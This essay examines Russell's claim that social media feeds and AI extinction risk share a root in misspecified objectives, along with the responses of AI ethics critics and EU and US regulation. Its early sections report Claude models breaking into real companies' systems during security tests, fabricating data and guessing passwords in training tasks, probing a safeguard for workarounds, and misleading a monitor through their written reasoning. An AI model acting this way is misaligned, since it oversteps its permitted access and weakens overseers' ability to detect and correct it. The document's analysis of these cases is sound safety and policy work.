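One incident fits the idea of a misspecified objective well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Its instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. In replays from the point where it found the company's system, it engaged with that system about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator, which supplied the missing instruction, cut it to zero.

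Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Much of its training took place in simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have inclined its models to assume they were in a simulation whenever they were unsure. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because an assumption that was usually true in training failed outside it. The match is imperfect because a mistaken belief about one's surroundings is different from a wrong goal. This tendency also doesn't explain why the model kept going as evidence mounted that the situation was real.

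Some of the training was also faulty in the way Russell describes. Anthropic found practice tasks with no legitimate solution, in which the model guessed passwords or made up data and excused this by noting that the website was fake. It suspects that models that learn to cheat in such tasks become more likely to cross boundaries elsewhere. But biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which is evidence against the rewards directly teaching it, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

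Anthropic identified one decision it regrets. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some tasks that the model could not properly complete, and on these it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found a second version, trained without them, much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks that leaving out these tasks probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Russell wants machines that ask when they are unsure, but the assessment does not link this penalty to the incidents.

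The Mythos 5 incident is therefore best described as a faulty test that exposed a fault in training. The training fault could be called a misspecified objective or goal misgeneralisation, depending partly on how the terms are defined. Tasks that reward a model for stopping add something missing from its objective, but they also give it more varied experience, which is how Shah and colleagues fixed their shield-collecting agents. User approval played a part only indirectly, through Anthropic's guess that customers would prefer the more usable model, much as OpenAI had trusted the users who liked its GPT-4o update.

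### From chatbots to extinction

These cases extend the shared-root claim beyond social media feeds. Training on approval produced manipulation in simulations and probably contributed to flattery in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Incomplete instructions contributed to an AI agent entering a real company's systems. Unlike a feed, the agents also had general capability and many ways of acting on the world.

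The incidents provide much less evidence that a capable machine would resist correction. Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error kept it running. When researchers added a safeguard to a replay, Mythos 5 sometimes looked for simple ways around it. That is a small step towards resistance, but the model was trying to finish its task rather than prevent anyone from retraining it.

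Greater ability also did not always make things worse, as Russell's saying about better AI and worse outcomes might suggest. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, never tried to escape its restricted environment in another simulated test, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, because better training outweighed the added capability. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests, so they may behave differently in real systems.

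More worryingly, a monitor that Anthropic uses to review its models' work afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A model can thus mislead its overseers without any sign that it intends to. In this case Anthropic could still examine the records, change the training and release a better-behaved successor. The argument that AI could cause extinction requires a machine that can prevent people from taking such steps, and none of these models prevented them.

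## Did the framing persuade AI ethics critics?

Russell's example of social media feeds should be most likely to persuade people to take extinction risk seriously if they already think feeds do harm. AI ethics researchers do, but many of them have regarded talk of extinction as a distraction.

The social media example seems to have persuaded very few AI ethics critics so far. One of the best-known critics now opposes fully autonomous AI and advises an association that Russell leads. But nobody appears to have said that his argument about social media feeds changed their mind about extinction risk.

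### What would count as persuasion

The clearest sign of persuasion would be a critic who cited Russell's argument and then revised her view of extinction risk. A joint statement is weaker evidence, because people sign the same text for different reasons. Joint research is weaker still, since two people can study social media feeds together while disagreeing about superintelligence. Greater worry after 2022 is also hard to attribute to Russell's argument, because ChatGPT and its successors may have contributed.

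An experiment could separate the effect of the framing from other influences. Researchers could show some ethics scholars the case for extinction risk by itself, show others the same case with social media feeds as the opening example, and then compare their views. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

The closest evidence comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI on the public. They report that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But they contrast near and distant dangers, whereas Russell connects them, so their results can't show whether hearing about a familiar harm makes an unfamiliar one more believable.

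### Keeping the feeds and dropping extinction

An early response from the ethics side accepted half of Russell's argument. In *Rise of the machines*, Wright (2022) summarised Russell's World Economic Forum podcast for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that explains AI ethics research to the public. Wright retold Russell's account of social media sympathetically and even included his idea that a machine unsure of its objective will ask permission.

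Yet Wright told readers that a robot uprising was "not really on the cards", and attributed that view to Russell. In the same podcast, Russell had warned that better AI would lead to worse outcomes. His fear has never depended on machines rebelling, so he could dismiss an uprising and still expect a catastrophe. Someone who read only Wright's summary would have learnt Russell's argument against social media feeds but concluded that he wasn't worried about extinction.

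This is one short article by the institute's partnerships manager, and it predates ChatGPT, but it suggests a weakness in Russell's example. His account of social media feeds is complete without the extinction argument, so a reader who cares about present harms can accept it and ignore the rest of his case.

Critics who know the argument better have also separated social media harms from extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss social media at some length and still call catastrophic misalignment speculative. Deborah Raji's paper with Dobbe on AI accidents included Netflix's recommender contest, but she said in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately.

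Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, chose recommender systems as the subject of a 2026 keynote. In her abstract, published in ACM RecSys' *Keynotes*, she warns that personalisation risks polarisation and that people with money or connections to the platform reach users first. She treats the design of a recommender as a set of ethical choices, and thinks that different priorities could widen what people know and can do. Russell would presumably agree that the present priorities are wrong, but her abstract doesn't mention him, misaligned objectives or extinction. An abstract is short, so the omission may mean nothing, though it does suggest that she can explain what is wrong with a feed without his framework.

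### The pause letter

The best-known clash between the two communities came in March 2023, over a letter that Russell signed but that did not use his argument about feeds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). In the letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

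The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. The paper's four authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, rejected the campaign. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the useful parts, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

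*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, blamed the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it and called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities served the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

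Four years after *Human Compatible*, four leading critics remained unpersuaded by warnings about losing control of AI. This is only indirect evidence about Russell's framing, because the letter they were answering didn't use it. A letter that opened with the record of social media might have annoyed them less, since feeds already cause harm. They would probably still have resisted it, because their statement starts from what people and corporations do, and the term "misspecified objective" doesn't identify who is responsible.

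Bristow and colleagues, including Luke Thorburn, who also co-wrote CHAI's guide to recommenders, explain why the vocabulary can put ethics researchers off. If a biased program deprives someone of a job or a loan, calling this "misalignment" can sound like a euphemism. The word implies two well-defined things that need lining up, which hides the question of whose goals the system should serve. It also leaves out people who have learnt to expect little. A woman who has stopped applying for better jobs may click only on advertisements for bad ones, and a system that shows her more of the same will look well aligned with what she wants. Russell's proposed machines would have to avoid that mistake.

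The three also identify a disagreement that better vocabulary wouldn't remove. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents they can't control. Ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all, and they could accept everything Russell says about feeds without changing that estimate.

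Relations with some of the critics got worse after the letter. In July 2023 Bender published the essay *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. Bristow and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it has hurt everyone else. Bristow and colleagues also describe a criticism, which Gebru helped to develop, that the fear of extinction and the pursuit of human-level AI come from the same family of ideologies. Some of these critics believe these ideologies are rooted in eugenics. By 2024 the dispute had become so personal that Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect individuals.

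### Mitchell and the association that Russell leads

Mitchell, by contrast, released a paper with three colleagues at Hugging Face in early 2025 that argued for the claim in its title, "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed". She discussed it in All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*. According to an attendee's account, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), she made the same demand that February in Paris, at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

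Russell had opened the conference by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, and was "currently pursuing a third option". According to *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, a report by the market research firm Forrester, several speakers shared his sense of existential urgency, including Mitchell and two of the most prominent scientists to have warned of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The report says these speakers agreed that nobody should pursue artificial general intelligence without knowing how to control it.

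This position is very different from the one Mitchell took in 2023, when she and her co-authors described powerful digital minds as imaginary. The change is the best evidence of a leading critic moving towards the safety community's concerns, but it is poor evidence that Russell's framing persuaded her. Forrester put several speakers' views into one sentence and may have obscured differences between them. A person can also oppose autonomous agents without expecting extinction, because an agent that acts unsupervised could spend someone's savings or publish their medical records. Companies were selling such agents by 2025, so Mitchell could object to them without speculating about distant machines. None of the accounts connects her position with social media.

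IASEAI is the most direct attempt to bring the two communities together. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation and IASEAI affiliate, traces the association to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When progress on international cooperation stalled, Russell chaired a steering committee, which began work in May 2024. The association became a non-profit that November and now has more than 2,000 members. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, published by SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto, names Russell as the association's president.

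Several people from the ethics side have taken part. Mitchell sits on one of the association's committees with Sasha Luccioni, one of her co-authors on the agents paper. Roytburg and Miller cite Luccioni's 2023 talk, "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", as a sign of how explicit the divide had become. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has also become an affiliate.

Mitchell's advisory role is more surprising because the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, helps fund the association. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million, and its 2026 page of the same name lists another of $1.95 million.

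She may have joined because she now shares more of Russell's fears, or equally because she wanted to make sure that an influential new body didn't forget about bias and labour. The Paris programme would have suited a member with either motive. Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell on simulated feeds, spoke about misalignment, while Kate Crawford, a critic of the AI industry, spoke about how more efficient AI can end up consuming more resources. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their own study at the association's second conference, complain that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

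Joint statements are just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the safety researchers David Krueger and David Manheim signed a statement from FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences, alongside the ethics researchers Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini. If this is evidence of persuasion at all, it seems to be evidence that the ethics community persuaded safety researchers, since the statement came from an ethics conference.

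*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a broader coalition behind it. Its supporters include ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign on extinction risk, and the Center for Humane Technology, which became known for criticising social media. The American Federation of Teachers, Parents RISE! and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it. One might expect such an alliance from Russell's framing, but the groups needed to agree only that humans should stay in charge of AI, not that feeds and superintelligence share a fault. They are also mostly campaigners and unions, who may find alliances easier than researchers do.

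### Do the two communities work together?

Roytburg and Miller looked for collaboration on a much larger scale. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then examined which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set had written papers together.

Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. More detailed figures imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers, and 17 were between one of each. If the same people had chosen their co-authors at random, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two communities.

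The separation is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. By the study's own keyword count, 51% of these authors had used the vocabulary of both fields. The published percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation either assigned each of those authors to one side or left them out.

The study's abstract also wrongly says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, when the results concern authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and 88.1% of those chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The two communities do depend on a few people to connect them, but almost any division of these authors would have produced the same dependence, because a few people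 have a great many co-authors.

The better evidence of a barrier is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled.

This evidence doesn't measure belief. Researchers may avoid each other because they attend different conferences and get money from different funders. The data also begin in 2020, the year after *Human Compatible*, and the main results combine all the years, so they can't show whether the gap narrowed as Russell's argument spread. Russell himself is hard to classify, since Roytburg and Miller cite a paper on regulation that he co-wrote as an example of ethics research on accountability.

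Social media feeds should be a promising subject for joint work. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' complaint that ethics researchers ask for things like "justice" without saying what to build. With a feed, both groups can argue over a specific ranking formula and test changes to it on real users, as Stray and colleagues did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, recommend this sort of cooperation on particular problems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has worked on both sides, on the simulated political feed and on the idea of accumulative existential risk. She and Gyevnár compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 laboratories and research groups. Ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers mostly focused on anticipating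 risks from growing capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Their method may miss the joint work most relevant here. They left out safety papers about particular applications of AI, such as electrical grids, so they could easily have excluded a study of recommenders by safety researchers.

They also warn against a shallow peace in which each community holds its own sessions at the same meeting and neither asks the other hard questions. People can then invoke the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities.

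CHAI has spent years and money on experiments with real social media feeds, and that work could be justified without appealing to superintelligence. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's standard, it is a change in priorities, and critics have more reason to trust it than anything in Russell's Senate testimony. An ethics researcher who read only that testimony and his 2019 essay might suspect him of using her subject to make his own look respectable, because both move quickly from feeds to superintelligence.

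Bristow and colleagues suggest another way such work could help. They recommend that people act as "surprising validators", who say openly when they agree with the other side. A prominent figure who warns about extinction and also says Instagram is hurting people now could play that role. This might make ethics researchers more willing to listen, even if it didn't make them fear extinction.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

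Many critics have a practical reason to resist the argument, whatever they think of its logic. They say that warnings about extinction divert limited attention, talent and money from people whom AI is already hurting. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, made this objection and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers.

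On a five-point scale, the extinction stories raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capacity to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and didn't clearly change in the third. People in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the potential impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. On balance the evidence is against distraction, at least among ordinary readers shortly after they have seen a few headlines.

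Hoes and Gilardi's finding reassures people who worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but it doesn't show whether Russell persuaded anyone. They studied members of the public, most of whom had no settled position to give up, and showed them stories about extinction that didn't include Russell's social media example. They also measured concern, which can rise for one danger without falling for another. Critics are often more worried about legislators' time and about grants, which foundations have to make from a fixed budget.

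The experiments also don't address the critics' suspicion about who benefits from talk of extinction. Companies can use it to make their products sound powerful and to steer regulators towards distant problems. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit this before the two groups cooperate, whether or not the danger is real. Russell could admit it without giving up any part of his argument about objectives.

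## Which harms the shared explanation covers, and whether they need the same rules

Critics also say that tracing AI harms to a shared cause lumps together harms that have little in common. Lawmakers who believed that every AI harm began with a badly written objective might ask engineers for better objectives when the problem was a fraudster, or a company that underpaid the people who label its data.

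### Six harms compared

One way to test the charge is to ask, for each harm, whether rewriting the system's objective and changing nothing else would remove it.

| Harm | Does a misspecified objective explain it? | Who is hurt | Can people undo it? | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive or polarising feeds | Partly, though the company may want the objective it has | Users, especially teenagers, and perhaps public debate | The formula, yes; lost years or a damaged childhood, no | A different ranking goal, and a reason for the company to adopt it |
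| Biased decisions | Sometimes, but poor data is often to blame | People wrongly refused a job, a loan or treatment | Often, if they can appeal in time | Better data, tests on each group, appeals, or not using the system |
| Exploited labour and data | No | Low-paid data workers, and people whose work or records companies take | Partly, through compensation | Labour, copyright and privacy law |
| Deliberate misuse | No, the system does what its user wants | The user's victims | A small fraud, yes; a pandemic, no | Limits on access, refusals, security and policing |
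| Flattering chatbots | Largely, because approval stands in for good advice | Users and the people around them | The model, within days; a decision based on its advice, perhaps not | Better reward signals and tests for flattery |
| Loss of control | Possibly, but goal misgeneralisation could also cause it | Potentially everyone | No, if the machine can stop people regaining control | Safer designs, and tests before anyone gives the system power |

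In his Senate testimony, which CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell listed bias and manipulation as separate risks. He linked manipulation to what the system maximises, but blamed bias on data that carry past prejudices, data that include too few people from some groups, and developers who misunderstand the setting where people will use their system.

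Suppose a company trains a program to recognise skin cancer from photographs, 95% of which show light skin. The program might be right 99% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, or about 98% overall. Giving dark skin more weight in the objective would not supply the missing photographs. A defender of the shared-root claim could still call the objective misspecified because it rewarded average accuracy and left out fairness, but if the word covers this case too, it means little more than "bad".

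Some bias does come from a misspecified objective, which Russell calls the King Midas problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Changing what it predicted removed much of the bias.

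Misuse, by contrast, can cause harm even when the objective is specified correctly, as in one case from Russell's testimony. Researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Russell accepts that safer designs won't help if someone deliberately deploys an unsafe system. Exploited labour fits his diagnosis even less, since labelling violent images for low pay harms workers before the finished system has maximised anything.

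Haven (2023) raised a broader objection in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, submitted to the Senate. Haven directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society. She argued that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose, and that technical work on alignment provides no way to ask whether the purpose is just. Her example was social media, which she thinks served corporate goals at the expense of democracy. Russell also uses social media as an example of a bad objective, but he judges the feed by what its users want rather than what the company wants.

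The charge of blurring is therefore fair against anyone who offers misspecified objectives as an explanation of AI harm in general. Russell doesn't go that far, but his framing does obscure that some harms are harder to undo than others, even among the harms it explains best. Regulators can monitor feeds and chatbots and correct them as problems appear, but rules against loss of control have to work before it happens.

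### What CHAI's leaders have asked for

CHAI's best-known proposal is modelled on drug regulation. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), the centre's executive director and Olaf Groth argued that news feeds can modify people's preferences, so a body like the US Food and Drug Administration should organise "digital-clinical trials" of the feeds before companies use them on billions of people. Russell made the same comparison in his interview with the World Economic Forum. He said that bad and fake medicines killed and injured hundreds of thousands of people before governments built a system to regulate medicines, which took about a century.

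A trial would suit a feed fairly well, because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions. The alternative algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, and a simple trial would need more than 20,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. A platform could easily run a trial of that size. But a pill stays the same after approval, whereas X has changed its ranking weights repeatedly, so a regulator would have to decide which changes to the feed require a new trial. It would also have to decide which changes in users count as harm, a question Russell has not answered.

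A trial is a weaker protection against a machine that might escape control, because a machine that hid its aims could pass. The trial itself could also cause damage, as when Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

In his testimony, Russell proposed several other rules:

- Governments would license AI providers and register their systems, and possibly large training runs.
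- Researchers would get access to systems and data wherever AI deals with large numbers of people.
- Providers would have to show that a system met safety requirements before selling it.
- Providers would need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies.
- A system that behaved unacceptably would leave the market immediately.

Russell wanted researchers to have access to data from both social media and chatbots, because either could shift public opinion without outsiders noticing. His rule for withdrawing systems that behave unacceptably is less general than it looks. His examples of such behaviour include a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and helping to develop biological weapons, but not manipulating users. So although he traced feeds and loss of control to the same fault, he mainly asked for research into feeds and for bans on behaviour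 that could lead to loss of control. That was sensible, given how little anyone could prove about feeds in 2023.

Taken literally, Russell's withdrawal rule would have removed Claude Mythos 5 from the market for its part in the 2026 break-ins, even though a badly configured test partly caused them.

Russell admitted that the scheme has a large gap, because nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that threaten human existence. He meant his basic requirements as a minimum and warned that a system could satisfy them all and still do harm.

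### How feeds dropped out of the AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for Amendment 740 to the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment would have added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the Act's list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, which face strict duties. Six weeks later, Russell told the US Senate that the vote reflected concern about manipulation.

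Two other amendments came closer to his diagnosis. Amendment 748 would have required providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's main optimisation goals in detail and in plain language. Amendment 758 would have required them to explain why their performance metrics were appropriate. With all three in force, Meta and TikTok would have had to state what their feeds maximise and justify the choice.

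Parliament's vote set only its negotiating position, and the EU's governments also had to agree to the law. MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* reports that negotiators rejected the amendment on recommenders. They kept a related one, which covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A feed that shifts votes as a side effect of being optimised for clicks would probably fall outside that wording, because nobody intended the shift. MLex adds that the Act could still cover recommenders through its provisions on self-employment.

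The EU's final AI Act relies mostly on the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, to regulate AI built into the largest platforms. Under *Recital 118* of the AI Act, such AI falls under the DSA's rules on risk. Regulators should presume that it meets the AI Act's matching duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

Amendments in 2026 kept this arrangement but changed who enforces it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, makes the European Commission's AI Office the only body that can enforce the AI Act against providers of AI in very large platforms. Under its recitals, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, examination of such systems starts with the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits. The same law postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December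 2, 2027, so platforms would not yet have to comply even if Parliament had won on amendment 740.

Part of the EU's AI Act could already apply to social media feeds. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, notes that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation took effect on February 2, 2025. The Act also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or hardship. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples include AI that uses "addictive reinforcement schedules" to encourage excessive play. A feed that hooked children in the same way might also be prohibited, but the guidelines aren't binding.

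### What the Digital Services Act requires of a feed

The DSA's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each company to assess the serious risks its service poses, including through its recommender, to things such as elections, children and users' wellbeing. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against those risks, and Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit. Article 40 lets approved researchers request platform data to study the risks. This is similar to what Russell wanted from the Senate.

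These DSA duties apply whatever a company intended, so the dispute over whether an engagement formula is a mistake or a choice matters much less. If the DSA had applied when Facebook's researchers warned about its 2018 formula, their finding would have been evidence of a risk that the company had a legal duty to reduce.

TikTok is the main test so far. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in 2025.

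The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* went further on November 6, 2026, because it concerned the recommender itself. The more videos of one kind a user watches, the more the feed supplies, and the Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first such action anywhere. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

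The mechanism that the Commission describes fits Russell's explanation, and the official's reference to the business model fits his critics', but the case doesn't depend on choosing between them. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok allegedly failed to assess the risk properly and failed to reduce it. Investigators found that TikTok had noticed some of the problems in its own assessments but had neither analysed them properly nor set up suitable safeguards. The Commission therefore doesn't need to prove that a feed changed people over several years, which experiments with real users have struggled to show.

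TikTok can still respond to the evidence, and the Commission has not made a final decision. The DSA also leaves the first assessment to the company, which has an incentive to find few problems.

### Laws on feeds and laws on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The laws that govern them respond to different dangers. The leading American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which The Paypers compares in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU regulates such models through a separate part of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 114* lists duties that include evaluating models before release, with attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and, where appropriate, outside testing.

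| Law | Who it covers | What triggers a duty | What the company must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines in the EU | Number of users | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks, with an outside audit | In force; findings on TikTok not final |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | The model's capability and reach | Safety tests and measures against serious risks | In force since August 2025 |
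| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Developing or releasing a frontier model, or a critical safety incident | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Developing a frontier model, or a critical safety incident | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

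SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A feed that made a million teenagers slightly more miserable would not count, however large the total harm. The slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would not count either, unless one of the shocks along the way was large enough by itself. The definition also leaves out flattering chatbots, since the GPT-4o update of 2025 was a clear failure of training but caused no catastrophe of this kind.

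California and New York have separate laws for feeds. In 2024, California passed SB 976 and New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act, both of which restrict "addictive feeds" for minors whose parents haven't consented. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user, not by what it maximises. A feed designed to improve a teenager's wellbeing could therefore still count as addictive if it used her past behaviour. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states has a similar limitation, since it restricts when and how long teenagers use the feed.

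None of these laws requires a company to prove that its system has the right objective, or to demonstrate safety before selling anything, as Russell says providers should. The American frontier laws mainly require companies to publish their own safety rules, while the DSA lets a regulator judge whether a platform's countermeasures work. In that respect, the law is stricter with social media feeds than with AI systems that might evade control. Illinois's frontier law goes somewhat further than the others. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

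### Which measures serve both aims

Harms with different causes can still need the same rules. Haven rejects alignment as an explanation of what went wrong with social media, and she thinks lawmakers should concentrate on present harms. Yet she told the Senate that testing before release, impact assessments and human review would also help catch new dangers, such as AI hijacking critical infrastructure. She also thinks the option of not using a system is essential, including for people worried about extinction.

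Senator Richard Blumenthal gave a similar list at the hearing where Russell testified. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he named licensing, outside testing and data access for researchers among the rules he thought both parties could support, and said Congress must not repeat its delay over social media. Yoshua Bengio told the same hearing that governments could reduce all AI harms by attending to who has access to a system, whether it acts as intended, how intelligent it is and how widely it can act. For a feed, whether it acts as intended matters far more than its intelligence or range of actions, which are both very limited.

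Outside testing serves both aims, but the tests differ. To test a feed, researchers need thousands of users and several months. To test a frontier model for loss of control, they try to provoke dangerous behaviour before release, and they have to consider whether the model is behaving well only because it has detected the test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported compulsory third-party tests at the hearing but warned that the science of testing was "in its infancy". A single agency could oversee both kinds of test but would need different experts for each.

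Incident reporting is harder to apply to social media feeds. A break-in has a date and a victim, but a feed's effect on a large population may appear only in averages. The equivalent for a feed might be an internal study that finds harm, and a useful law would require companies to report such studies.

The present rules may also leave warning signs from frontier models unreported. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, although it also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The 2026 break-ins by Claude models hurt nobody physically, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so they probably did not meet that definition. Anthropic chose to disclose them anyway. A law meant to prevent an irreversible disaster should require reports of such near misses, because they may be the only warnings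 before it happens.

Protecting whistleblowers clearly helps with both kinds of harm. The public learnt about Facebook's 2018 formula from a former employee's documents, and SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

Other measures serve only one aim. Turning personalisation off by default could help people who use feeds, but it would not stop a machine from escaping. Protecting a frontier model from theft matters a great deal for preventing misuse and loss of control, but hardly at all for feeds. The same is true of Russell's most ambitious proposal, chips that run software only if it comes with proof that it is safe. He acknowledged that this would be a "huge lift" for governments and industry.

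The EU now has the institutions to regulate both kinds of harm together, because the Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and its AI Office oversees the most capable models. But under the 2026 amendments, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission learnt from TikTok's files in a DSA investigation how a recommender exploits lonely users, the AI Office would need TikTok's permission to use those files against the company under the AI Act.
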